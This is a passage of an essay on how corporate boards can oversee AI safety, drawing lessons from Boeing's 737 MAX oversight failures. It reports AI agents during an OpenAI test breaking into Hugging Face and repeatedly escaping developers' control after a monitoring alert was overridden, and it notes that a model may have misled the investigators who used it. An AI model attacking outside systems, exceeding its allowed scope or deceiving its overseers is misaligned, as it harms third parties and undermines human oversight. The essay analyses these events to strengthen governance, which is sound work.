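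### The duty to have a reporting system

Shareholders can sue directors for failing to oversee the company, under a doctrine named after the 1996 *Caremark* decision. Zurn (2021) explained in *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* that directors are liable only if they made no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. Shareholders must also show that the directors were not just careless but acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were not doing their job. The judge in *Caremark* called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

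The claims became somewhat easier to bring after *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring management to report on it. Managers received warnings, but nothing in the minutes suggests that they passed these on to the directors, who heard only favourable news. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. It held that directors must at least try to set up board-level monitoring of the company's central risks, and that following the food safety regulations did not count as doing so. Courts then applied *Marchand* to a drug company and an auto parts company, as Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* notes, and later to Boeing.

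### What Boeing's directors did not receive

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Delaware judge Morgan Zurn based her account of the board on the shareholders' complaint and company documents. The case settled before trial, so the directors never got to contest that account with their own evidence, but the documents are still damaging.

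No committee of Boeing's board had the job of overseeing aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk but concentrated on money and production, and it never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX. Employees' safety complaints went to an internal panel of middle managers with no link to the board. A manager at the 737 plant wrote that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing plane, and the board never heard about it. Before the first 737 MAX crash, the board apparently had no briefing on MCAS, the flight-control software that contributed to the crash.

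After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, waited a week to write to the directors, and told them he believed the planes were safe. The American aviation regulator estimated that without a software fix there would be a fatal crash every two to three years, and Boeing's own analysis also found the risk unacceptable. Management did not brief the board on the danger. The directors held one optional phone call and kept no minutes. In December they set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash and other matters. On 25 February 2019 they decided to delay any investigation of their own, and 13 days later a second plane crashed.

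Missing information explains only part of the directors' failure. In November 2018 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about the system from airlines and pilots. A director, Arthur Collins, forwarded a news summary to Muilenburg and expected him to brief the board. Muilenburg, who had the most to lose, called the report "categorically false". The directors accepted his account, and nothing indicates that they pressed him further.

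After the second crash, Collins proposed spending a whole board meeting on quality. He recalled that every board meeting at Medtronic, a medical device company, had begun with product safety, before any financial results. This was the best suggestion anyone on the board made, but it came several months too late. Zurn treated his emails as evidence that the directors knew what they should have been doing.

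The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle the case, according to the Associated Press' *Judge OKs Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max*. The shareholders' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser describe the other terms in *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*. Boeing agreed to have at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to separate the jobs of chair and chief executive. Its chief safety and compliance officers must report to the board's safety committee, which Boeing had created in 2019. This reporting requirement is probably the most useful reform, since directors can notice when a required report doesn't arrive. Boeing also promised employees an ombudsperson for safety concerns, but that person reports to the chief safety officer, so complaints still pass through a manager before reaching the board.

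None of these rulings concerns AI, and it isn't clear whether anyone has brought this kind of claim over the safety of a model. Such a claim would be hard to win. A company with a safety committee has at least tried to set up a system, even if the committee learns little. Courts have also been strictest where outside rules govern the central risk, and the rules for AI models are newer and less extensive than those for aircraft. Shareholders sue over losses to the company, which may be small even if a model does great harm to other people. They might do better by arguing that directors ignored warnings, and OpenAI's directors can't deny that the Hugging Face break-in was one.

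### From the test team to the board

At OpenAI, a test result may pass through the testers' managers, the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive before the board's committee sees it. Each may reasonably shorten the write-up, for example by moving a caveat to an appendix.

Managers can also change the meaning of a message when they relay it to their superiors. In July 2018, Boeing's test department warned executives in a letter that safety margins were shrinking. A director of employee relations passed the letter to the chief engineer, describing it as a request for more pay and benefits.

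Sometimes the company never collects the facts. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained in Constantin's report that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A board paper listing the alerts from that test would accurately have shown none, so directors would have needed to ask whether the monitoring was switched on.

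Anthropic has had a similar arrangement. Under the October 2024 version of its framework, staff wrote the reports, and the chief executive decided together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the framework. The officer was Jared Kaplan, who understands the models far better than any outside director could. But he is also a founder with a very large shareholding, so he is not an independent check on a launch. Management now has to make its case to the board and the Trust before launch, at least for releases it justifies partly by arguing that they add little risk.

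The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the right to attend meetings of OpenAI Group's board and its committees. He also gets everything that management regularly shares with that board, plus anything else it shares with the board about AI safety and security. Management therefore may not brief the company's directors on safety or security without telling him. But the memorandum entitles him only to what the board receives, which is much less than the staff know. At Boeing in 2018, a person with the same rights would have received Muilenburg's reassuring emails and an invitation to the optional phone call.

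The memorandum also sets no deadline for sending papers to Kolter before a release. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers even provide the yearly training on directors' duties for those who sit on both boards.

The Foundation could get much more from another clause, which requires OpenAI Group to provide, free of charge, the employees, research, models and tools that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The company can't end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. Since the mission includes the safety of advanced AI, the Foundation could presumably ask to question the people who ran a test, or to have someone repeat the test on the model.

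The clause was probably not written for that purpose. It also covers "operational and programmatic support", which sounds more like help running a charity, and any access to advanced research must protect the value of the company's intellectual property. The right belongs to the Foundation, so the safety committee may need a vote of the Foundation's full board to use it, and nearly all of that board's members also sit on the company's board. The employees who answer the committee's questions still work for the chief executive. Even so, this right is the best tool the Foundation has for checking the board papers. The committee could test it by asking to speak to one engineer and see one set of test results before the need is urgent.

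### A board paper for a release

Directors can also get better information from management by deciding in advance what a release paper must contain. Seven items would cover most of the information that Boeing's board didn't get. The examples for an AI release are invented.

| Item | What Boeing's directors could have learned | Example for an AI release |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | The plane is safe if pilots react quickly to an MCAS fault | With its safeguards on, the model cannot break into a defended network by itself |
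| Evidence | Boeing assumed a reaction within four seconds, though one slower than ten could be catastrophic | It failed on all 20 test networks, with one attempt and two hours on each |
| Failed tests | A Boeing pilot found MCAS "running rampant" in a simulator | The misuse filter missed 9 of 300 harmful requests, and one test crashed and was never repeated |
| Dissent | An engineer asked whether relying on one sensor was dangerous | The head of cyber testing wants two more weeks, and explains why in her own words |
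| Changes since the last version | Boeing let MCAS act at lower speeds but did not update its safety assessment | Training continued for nine days after the main tests |
| Time spent testing | Boeing was months behind Airbus and rushed the design | 11 days, compared with 25 for the previous model |
| What would reverse the recommendation | A finding that one bad sensor could push the nose down repeatedly | One successful break-in when testers allow ten attempts |

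Management's safety claims should be specific, because the word "safe" is too vague for anyone to disprove. If the evidence appears beside each claim, directors can see which claims are supported by only a weak test, or by none. The evidence should include the conditions of each test, such as the number of attempts and whether monitoring was running.

When a summary leaves out a failed test, it is usually because somebody has fixed the problem or thinks the test was badly designed. That person is often right, but the directors should hear the explanation. The paper should also include the number of tests that staff planned and then dropped, because a test that would have failed leaves no bad result to report if nobody runs it.

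Dissenters should write their own paragraph, because a manager's summary may change their complaint, as happened with the test department's letter. If several papers in a row report no dissent, directors should doubt that everyone agrees and ask a few of the testers directly.

The section on changes matters more for AI than for aircraft, because a company can retrain a model between the test and the launch. Staff may describe results from an earlier version as if they applied to the final one, perhaps without noticing. Directors need almost no technical knowledge to interpret the time spent on testing, so any of them can ask why a more capable model was tested for less than half as long as the previous one.

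Before the last tests finish, management should write down which results would reverse its recommendation. If it can't name any, the recommendation doesn't depend on the evidence, and the directors have good reason to decide for themselves. If it names one and the tests then produce it, management will find that result harder to explain away.

The case for this format rests mainly on failures like Boeing's. An example of a board that used it and made a better decision would be stronger evidence. Using the format would also take staff time during a busy launch. But staff should already have all seven facts, and the directors will want to know if they don't.

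### When more paper hides more

Management can defeat these requirements by giving directors more than they have time to read. On the day before the Morgans vote, Kalisman received 462 pages, including a 91-page draft exchange agreement and an 83-page bank commitment letter. If he had read for 15 hours without a break, he would have had about two minutes per page. Long papers also let management excuse itself after a disaster by pointing to a warning hundreds of pages in.

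Directors can limit the main paper to about eight pages, put the complete list of tests in an appendix, and postpone the vote if the paper arrives less than a week before it. An urgent safety fix would justify an exception to the one-week rule, but a launch date that marketing has already announced would not. But the page limit gives management more freedom to choose what goes in the main paper.

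Random checks help directors catch misleading descriptions of test results. Suppose the appendix lists 60 tests and the main paper describes six of them misleadingly. A director who picks five tests at random and reads the full results has a 42% chance of finding at least one of the six. Picking ten raises the chance to 68%. If only one description is misleading, checking ten tests has a 17% chance of finding it, so random checks work much better against a habit of selective reporting than against a single omission. The director must also be able to recognise a misleading description, which for many tests takes technical help.

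Company lawyers may also object that a paper full of failed tests and dissent would help anyone who sues. That concern is valid, since shareholders can obtain board papers. But sparse records are risky too. Zurn thought it reasonable to infer that if helpful information was missing from the records Boeing had handed over, it didn't exist. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) concluded that boards should document their safety oversight in a form they can show to shareholders.

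The 2025 change in the law gives management a stronger reason to leave bad news in the staff's own files, where shareholders can rarely reach it. Boeing's shareholders obtained more than 44,100 documents before they sued. Under the new rules, which Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025) explains, they might have received only minutes, board papers and a few other formal records. Directors can still see the staff's files, because their right under section 220(d) isn't limited to formal records. They should occasionally compare a board paper with the files behind it, preferably while they are on good terms with management, so that nobody takes the request as an accusation.

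## Getting facts that do not pass through the chief executive

Even the staff's own files contain only what somebody chose to write down, so directors also need people who can speak to them without going through the chief executive. Employees can report concerns, internal auditors can check the company's controls, outside evaluators can test its models, and investigators can reconstruct incidents.

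The June 2026 warning at OpenAI shows how quickly such a channel may have to work. A monitoring tool raised the alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the later dates. OpenAI opened a security investigation on 5 July and then paused some of its tests. It approved restarting them on 7 July, and its agents began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July. To be of any use, a channel had to carry a concern from a few engineers to a director within those 14 days.

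### Reports from staff

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to let certain employees report safety concerns anonymously inside the company. The employee must believe in good faith that the company has broken the law, or that its activities present "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. An engineer who merely thought the June test was getting out of hand might have decided that the concern didn't qualify.

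Under California's AI whistleblower law, the company must send monthly updates on its response to an employee who makes a report. It must also inform its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone the report accuses. This exception is the best part of the law for outside directors, because a complaint that the chief executive misled them should reach them without reaching him. Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025) describes the quarterly material as summaries, while Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* describes it as the disclosures and the company's responses themselves. Whoever writes a summary can soften the complaint, so directors should ask for the employee's own words.

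Quarterly reporting is also too slow for some dangers. If a company sends the reports at the end of each quarter, one filed on 2 July may not reach the directors until the end of September. The law sets only a minimum, so a board could order the company to forward urgent reports the same day.

Many people who might notice a danger can't use the channel to report it. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents can report catastrophic risks, though all employees can most likely report violations of the law. A product engineer who stumbled on a catastrophic risk might not qualify. The maximum penalty is also too small to deter OpenAI. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators cut it from $10 million to $1 million during the bill's passage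 and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

Employees can also report concerns to California's attorney general, who must start publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* argues that the attorney general's office will need people who can tell whether a technical complaint is true, and notes that the office has announced plans to hire an AI expert. Directors should read the annual summaries, because if one describes a problem they have never heard of, their own reporting channel may not be working.

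Whether directors learn of an employee's concern depends partly on who receives the report first. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's framework, staff could anonymously report breaches of the framework to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, and reports about his own conduct could go to directors. OpenAI also published its policy on raising concerns in 2024. American law is stricter about accounting. Since 2002, it has required a listed company's audit committee, made up entirely of outside directors, to set up its own procedure for employees' anonymous complaints about the accounts. Anthropic now has to comply with this too. An Anthropic employee can therefore report doubts about revenue figures through a procedure that directors control, but may not have such a procedure for doubts about a cyber evaluation.

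In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for something similar. Their open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. It also asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed. By then, OpenAI had dropped clauses that required employees to stay silent and let the company revoke stock options it had already granted. Altman confirmed the change that summer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. SB 53 has since given some employees an anonymous channel, but not to an independent expert body.

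Employees still have reason to fear for their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the outside report on the Hugging Face attack, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. In November California sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks and also accused it of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). No court has tested that accusation.

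OpenAI may have been right about all three researchers. But a tester deciding whether to file a report will have seen the news and won't know the details. Outside directors could reassure that tester by reviewing for themselves every dismissal of someone who has raised a safety concern or worked with an outside evaluator.

### Internal audit

Internal auditors look for problems even when no employee has been worried enough to report one. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, proposed in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that AI companies employ such auditors to check whether their risk controls work. The auditors would report to the board, usually through its audit committee, rather than to the managers they check.

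The proposal follows the "three lines" model common in banks and other large companies. Teams that build and run products manage the risks they create. Risk and compliance specialists set limits and challenge those teams. Both groups answer to management, while internal auditors examine everyone's work and answer to the board. At OpenAI, the researchers who run a cyber test manage its risks and the Safety Advisory Group challenges them, but nobody appears to audit model safety work for the board.

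Suppose management tells the board that staff monitor every high-risk test. An auditor could pick 20 tests from the last quarter and check the logs to see whether monitoring was on. This takes access and patience more than AI expertise. An auditor with a short checklist might well have found the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before the attack on Hugging Face. The directors would then have received a written finding, management's reply and a deadline for the fix, and they could have asked at the next meeting whether it was done.

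Schuett concedes that audits slow people down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that audits help only if the auditors are good enough to recognise a bad practice. Capture is harder if the board, rather than the chief executive, hires, pays and, if necessary, dismisses the head of audit. Otherwise the chief executive can understaff the unit or promote its head into a job that depends on the chief executive's goodwill.

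A follow-up paper, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), weighs independence against information security in deciding who should do the audits. Employees can see secret material with less risk of a leak, but their careers depend on the company. An outside firm is freer to criticise, but hiring one lets more outsiders see how the company trains its models. The paper also considers how often to audit, since a yearly audit could miss an entire generation of models and a monthly one would take testers away from testing.

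Auditors are also better at checking whether staff follow a rule than at judging whether the rule is good. If OpenAI had no rule that such an alert must stop a test, an auditor would have found nothing wrong with the decision of 27 June.

Schuett wrote that no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function, and that the first to set one up would get most of the good publicity. Big listed companies such as Alphabet do employ internal auditors, largely for accounts and compliance. There is no public sign that any developer has since asked such a unit to audit model safety. This is hard to excuse, since a team of ten would cost very little compared with one large training run.

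### Outside evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access much like an employee's. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In the White House accord later that month, six companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had made very different arrangements.

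Anthropic began with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic funds the work directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. They have a point, because a harsh report could cost Accenture far more than its evaluation fee.

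Then, in October, Anthropic gave internal access to six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. They received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't block publication, but it can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit that does narrower reviews, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

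METR accepts no payment for such work, though developers give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report about AI automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other flaws, Anthropic had relied on a survey with problems in its sample size and the framing of its questions. An outside director without technical training can use a criticism like this because it concerns the quality of management's argument.

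In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with Anthropic's documents. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams. He is probably right that much will go unreviewed, but Anthropic's directors currently have nobody else with comparable access who doesn't work for management.

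OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The terms are tighter, as described by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way.
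- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower job than METR had proposed.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and publish some of what it learns.

In many cases OpenAI also approves the research teams' members and chooses which employees they may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This falls well short of what Altman promised, though OpenAI calls it a first phase, and few companies in any industry show outsiders unfinished products and the data behind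 them. An assessor with an employee's access might have come across the June alert in internal messages, but these assessors can't read the company's Slack.

The published terms don't mention any duty to report to the board, so directors may hear the assessors' findings from management, or at the same time as the public. A board can change this by adding a clause to each contract that requires the assessor to send its full report to the safety committee on the day it goes to management, and allows the assessor to call the committee's chair if anyone refuses it access. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep trade secrets out of a public report, but those reasons don't apply to its own directors. The committee should also find out whether Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire receive money from OpenAI, and what share of their income it makes up.

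Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation may hold back, even if they take no money. METR said it had tried not to invite striking comparisons between the developers covered in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A reader commented that, by METR's own account, a company could have left the exercise without anyone knowing. Even a fully independent evaluator would have weak tools. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to generalize results much beyond the settings in which researchers test a model.

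Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, and some members of Congress want independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. A company can't quietly withdraw from a compulsory audit when the findings are bad. But an auditor whom management chooses and pays still has a reason to please management. Since 2002, American law has addressed this problem in accounting by requiring a listed company's audit committee to appoint, pay and oversee the outside auditor. A board could handle safety audits the same way without waiting for a law.

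### Investigations after an incident

OpenAI itself arranged the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Its spokesperson later said it had commissioned the report, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, published a joint report on 26 August. OpenAI published its own report the same day, and the investigators had not seen it in advance.

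The outside investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits, because they kept finding gaps in the data as they drafted their report. At first they had about 285 records of individual agents' actions, selected by OpenAI. For the last visit OpenAI gave them a much fuller set of 1,196, and they revised the report substantially. A board that had acted on the first draft would have relied on far less evidence. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers, whom they found forthcoming. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

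There was far too much for three people to read, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found several mistakes that they had missed for some time, and they could not rule out that the model had misled them. They disclosed these weaknesses, which makes the rest of the report easier to trust.

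The scope was a bigger limit for directors. OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what the agents did and why. They excluded whether the safeguards were effective, whether OpenAI's own investigation was sound, whether its planned repairs would work and whether the incident was part of a pattern. A board most needs an outsider to answer those questions because they concern management's performance. California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, the report covers one of those cases in great detail and contains little about the others. Directors might start by checking whether they learned of that number before the attorney general did.

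OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. In return, the investigators could state whether anything important was missing, and they wrote that nothing was, except where noted. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admitted worrying that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and said this had affected some editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator hired by the board would have less reason to worry about whether management would invite investigators again.

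OpenAI (2026) announced in July that the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the company's wider review. The investigators gave the company a private report with over 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed only thirty of them to be published. It would have been worth an afternoon of the committee's time to read the private version or meet the investigators without management, but there is apparently no public record of whether it did either.

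The public report came out 44 days after the attack ended and two days before OpenAI restarted its largest training run. Agreeing on terms took part of that time. Shortly before those terms were settled, METR had listed what it thinks a thorough investigation needs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The list includes running the models involved, reading complete records, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. A board could agree on such terms with an investigator in advance, so that work starts within days of an incident and the directors choose the questions.

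### Private meetings with safety staff

Directors could learn a lot more easily by talking to the people who run the tests. In 2024 OpenAI said that its safety committee would benefit from "regular engagement with representatives from OpenAI's safety and security teams". If management picks the representatives and sits in on the meeting, the directors will mostly hear what the board paper already told them. The New York Stock Exchange requires audit committees to meet the internal auditors separately from management, because people describe their boss's work differently when the boss is absent.

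In a private meeting, a director can ask a tester whether she would release the model if it were up to her, or which test she wanted to run but couldn't. Sutskever and Murati confided in OpenAI's outside directors in 2023, and they are unlikely to have said the same things in front of Altman.

That history also explains why a chief executive might dislike such meetings. If he learns that directors are interviewing his staff, he may suspect that they are preparing to dismiss him, and he may tell them less. He may also let the staff know that he is watching. Some employees will misuse these meetings, for example to reopen a technical argument they have lost, in front of people less able to judge it. The loss of trust is a real harm, but probably a smaller one than at an ordinary company, because management at a frontier lab already has little reason to share technical facts with outside directors.

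Meeting staff on a fixed schedule, every quarter and before each major release, avoids much of the suspicion because the chief executive can't infer the directors' intentions from a meeting. The directors should choose some of the participants themselves from a list of everyone who worked on the tests. Before acting on a factual claim, they should put it to management and hear the response, unless the claim is about the chief executive's honesty. They also need to protect their sources. If only three people know that a test failed, mentioning it to management exposes all three, so the director should first look for a document that shows the failure and ask for it.

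A scheduled meeting would have fallen between 27 June and 11 July only by luck. But engineers who had met a director in the spring and had her phone number could have called her that evening.

The ratings in this table assume that internal audit and private meetings work as proposed above and that the other channels work as their current terms describe.

| Channel | Independence from management | Speed | Technical depth |
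|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous staff reports under SB 53 | Moderate: the company runs the channel, but an accused officer doesn't receive the report | Up to three months, unless the board asks for urgent reports at once | High when a tester writes the report, though directors may need help to understand it |
| Internal audit of model safety | High if the board hires and pays the head of audit | Weeks or months | Good on whether staff follow the rules, weak on whether a model is dangerous |
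| METR at Anthropic | High: METR takes no payment, and Anthropic can't block publication | Continuous access, with slower written reports | High, but six people can cover only part of the company |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Low to moderate: OpenAI controls much of their access to staff | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | High on a few narrow questions |
| The METR and Redwood investigation | Moderate: OpenAI set the dates and could redact the report | 44 days after the attack ended | High on what the agents did, with management's response out of scope |
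| Private meetings with safety staff | High if directors choose whom they meet | The same day, if staff can phone a director | As high as the directors can follow |

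## Choosing directors and giving them staff

When a tester reports a worrying result to a director, the director needs to be able to tell whether it is serious. People who can do that have usually learned how by building frontier models, or by advising or investing in the companies that build them. A board that wants technical knowledge will therefore often have to accept a director with some tie to the industry. If it refuses all such ties, it will mostly get lawyers, generals and executives from other fields.

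Current financial ties to the company are worse than past employment there. A former employee may go easy on old colleagues, but no longer depends on the company for a job or promotion. A paid adviser can lose income by voting against a release, and an investor gains directly from one. A sensible rule would let former employees serve as directors but exclude anyone who has other income from the company or a stake in it. This would still rule out some good candidates, because researchers who leave an AI company may keep their shares.

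American antitrust law also generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors, but *Anticompetitive Directors* (Miles, Lemley and Van Loo, 2025) found shared directors at competing companies throughout the economy. Many were senior figures at investment firms with money in both companies. An AI company that recruits an investor for their industry knowledge may get a director who also hears a competitor's launch plans. That director would find it hard to consider a delay without thinking about which of their companies would benefit.

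### Kolter and Christiano

Zico Kolter has held other jobs in the industry, though he has no known history as an OpenAI employee. When OpenAI (2024) announced his appointment that August, he was chief expert at the engineering company Bosch and chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup. He had earlier been chief data scientist at the software company C3.ai. He also knew OpenAI's founders well enough to attend its launch party in 2015, according to O'Brien.

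Kolter's research suits the job unusually well. In 2023 his team showed that automated methods could get past the safeguards of large language models, so management should find it hard to mislead him about whether a model's safeguards work. His role at Gray Swan is the most likely to create a conflict of interest, because AI developers are natural customers for a company that sells AI security. If OpenAI is a customer, Kolter advises one of OpenAI's suppliers while judging OpenAI's safety. He could deal with this by publishing how much Gray Swan earns from OpenAI and staying out of any decision that relies on Gray Swan's work.

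Paul Christiano has closer ties to OpenAI, where he led alignment research for four years. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and then evaluated frontier models for the US government. He was also briefly one of Anthropic's trustees, so he has now helped oversee two competing companies at different times.

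Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. According to the Foundation's own notice, he is a director of the Foundation and a member of its Safety and Security Committee, but only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Like Kolter, he therefore probably lacks a director's legal right to inspect the company's records.

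Christiano remains a senior technical adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to a footnote in the notice, he will recuse himself in that role from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Recusal from evaluations protects OpenAI's competitors, whose unreleased models he might otherwise see, but the government also loses one of its best evaluators. The footnote doesn't make clear what he should do about general standards that would bind both OpenAI and other companies. Staying out of those discussions too would be safer, but it might leave him little to do at CAISI.

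In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that rapid progress could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and called these numbers subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly, and said that joining neither endorses nor criticises the company's safety practices.

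A director who publishes such views before his first meeting is unlikely to be management's friend. But management may discount his objections by saying that he would worry about any model. His approval might then carry more weight than his refusal, because people expect him to be hard to satisfy.

The committee had four members in September 2024 and still had four in November 2025. If they were the same people and none has left, Christiano is the fifth. Kolter and Christiano know machine learning, and Paul Nakasone, who once led US Cyber Command, may be better than either at judging a cyberattack. Nicole Seligman's legal experience should help with rules and disclosures. But none of the five made a career in biology, so the committee would need help deciding whether a model could assist someone in making a pathogen. Anthropic's equivalent committee at least includes the head of a drug company.

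### What expert directors did at banks

Adding experts to a board may not make a company more cautious. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, many people blamed bank directors who had not understood what their banks were buying. But Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis. These banks did slightly better than others in the good years and much worse during the crisis. The pattern was not due to powerful chief executives choosing experts who would not challenge them.

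*Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2010), an earlier draft, covered up to 322 institutions a year, each with more than $1 billion in assets. The final figures may differ. An expert was anyone who worked at a financial institution, held a finance job elsewhere, taught a subject such as finance or accounting, or invested professionally. Even by this broad definition, only 27% of independent directors were experts in 2008, and about a quarter of the institutions had none. Large banks with more experts also held less capital to absorb losses.

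The likely explanation is that the experts were serving shareholders well. Shareholders keep the profit when a bank's gamble succeeds, but deposit insurance and government bailouts cover part of the loss when it fails. A director who understands the gamble and works for the shareholders has good reason to encourage it.

The study can't prove that experts caused the extra risk, because banks that wanted to take more risk may have hired more of them. Minton and colleagues also mention a study that measured expertise by years of banking experience and got very different results. Banks also need directors who understand them. Hau, Radach and Thum (2024) argue that members of German banks' supervisory boards must understand complex products and global financial markets, and report that competence varied greatly among these boards during the crisis.

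Part of the banking result probably carries over to AI. Shareholders in an AI company gain from a successful launch, while people outside the company would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. A technically skilled director with a lot of shares might use that skill to find reasons to accept a risk. But most of the experts in the study were finance professionals, whose closest equivalents in AI are investors and technology executives. Christiano is more like a former bank examiner who has spent years studying how banks fail. OpenAI's charter also tells directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety issues, and probably no bank in the study gave its directors a similar instruction.

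Expertise helps a director see a risk, but how they respond depends on what they want and how the company pays them. Boards should therefore pay safety committee members in cash, with no shares or options, and ask candidates when they last argued against something that would have benefited them.

### Do committees of outsiders lose information?

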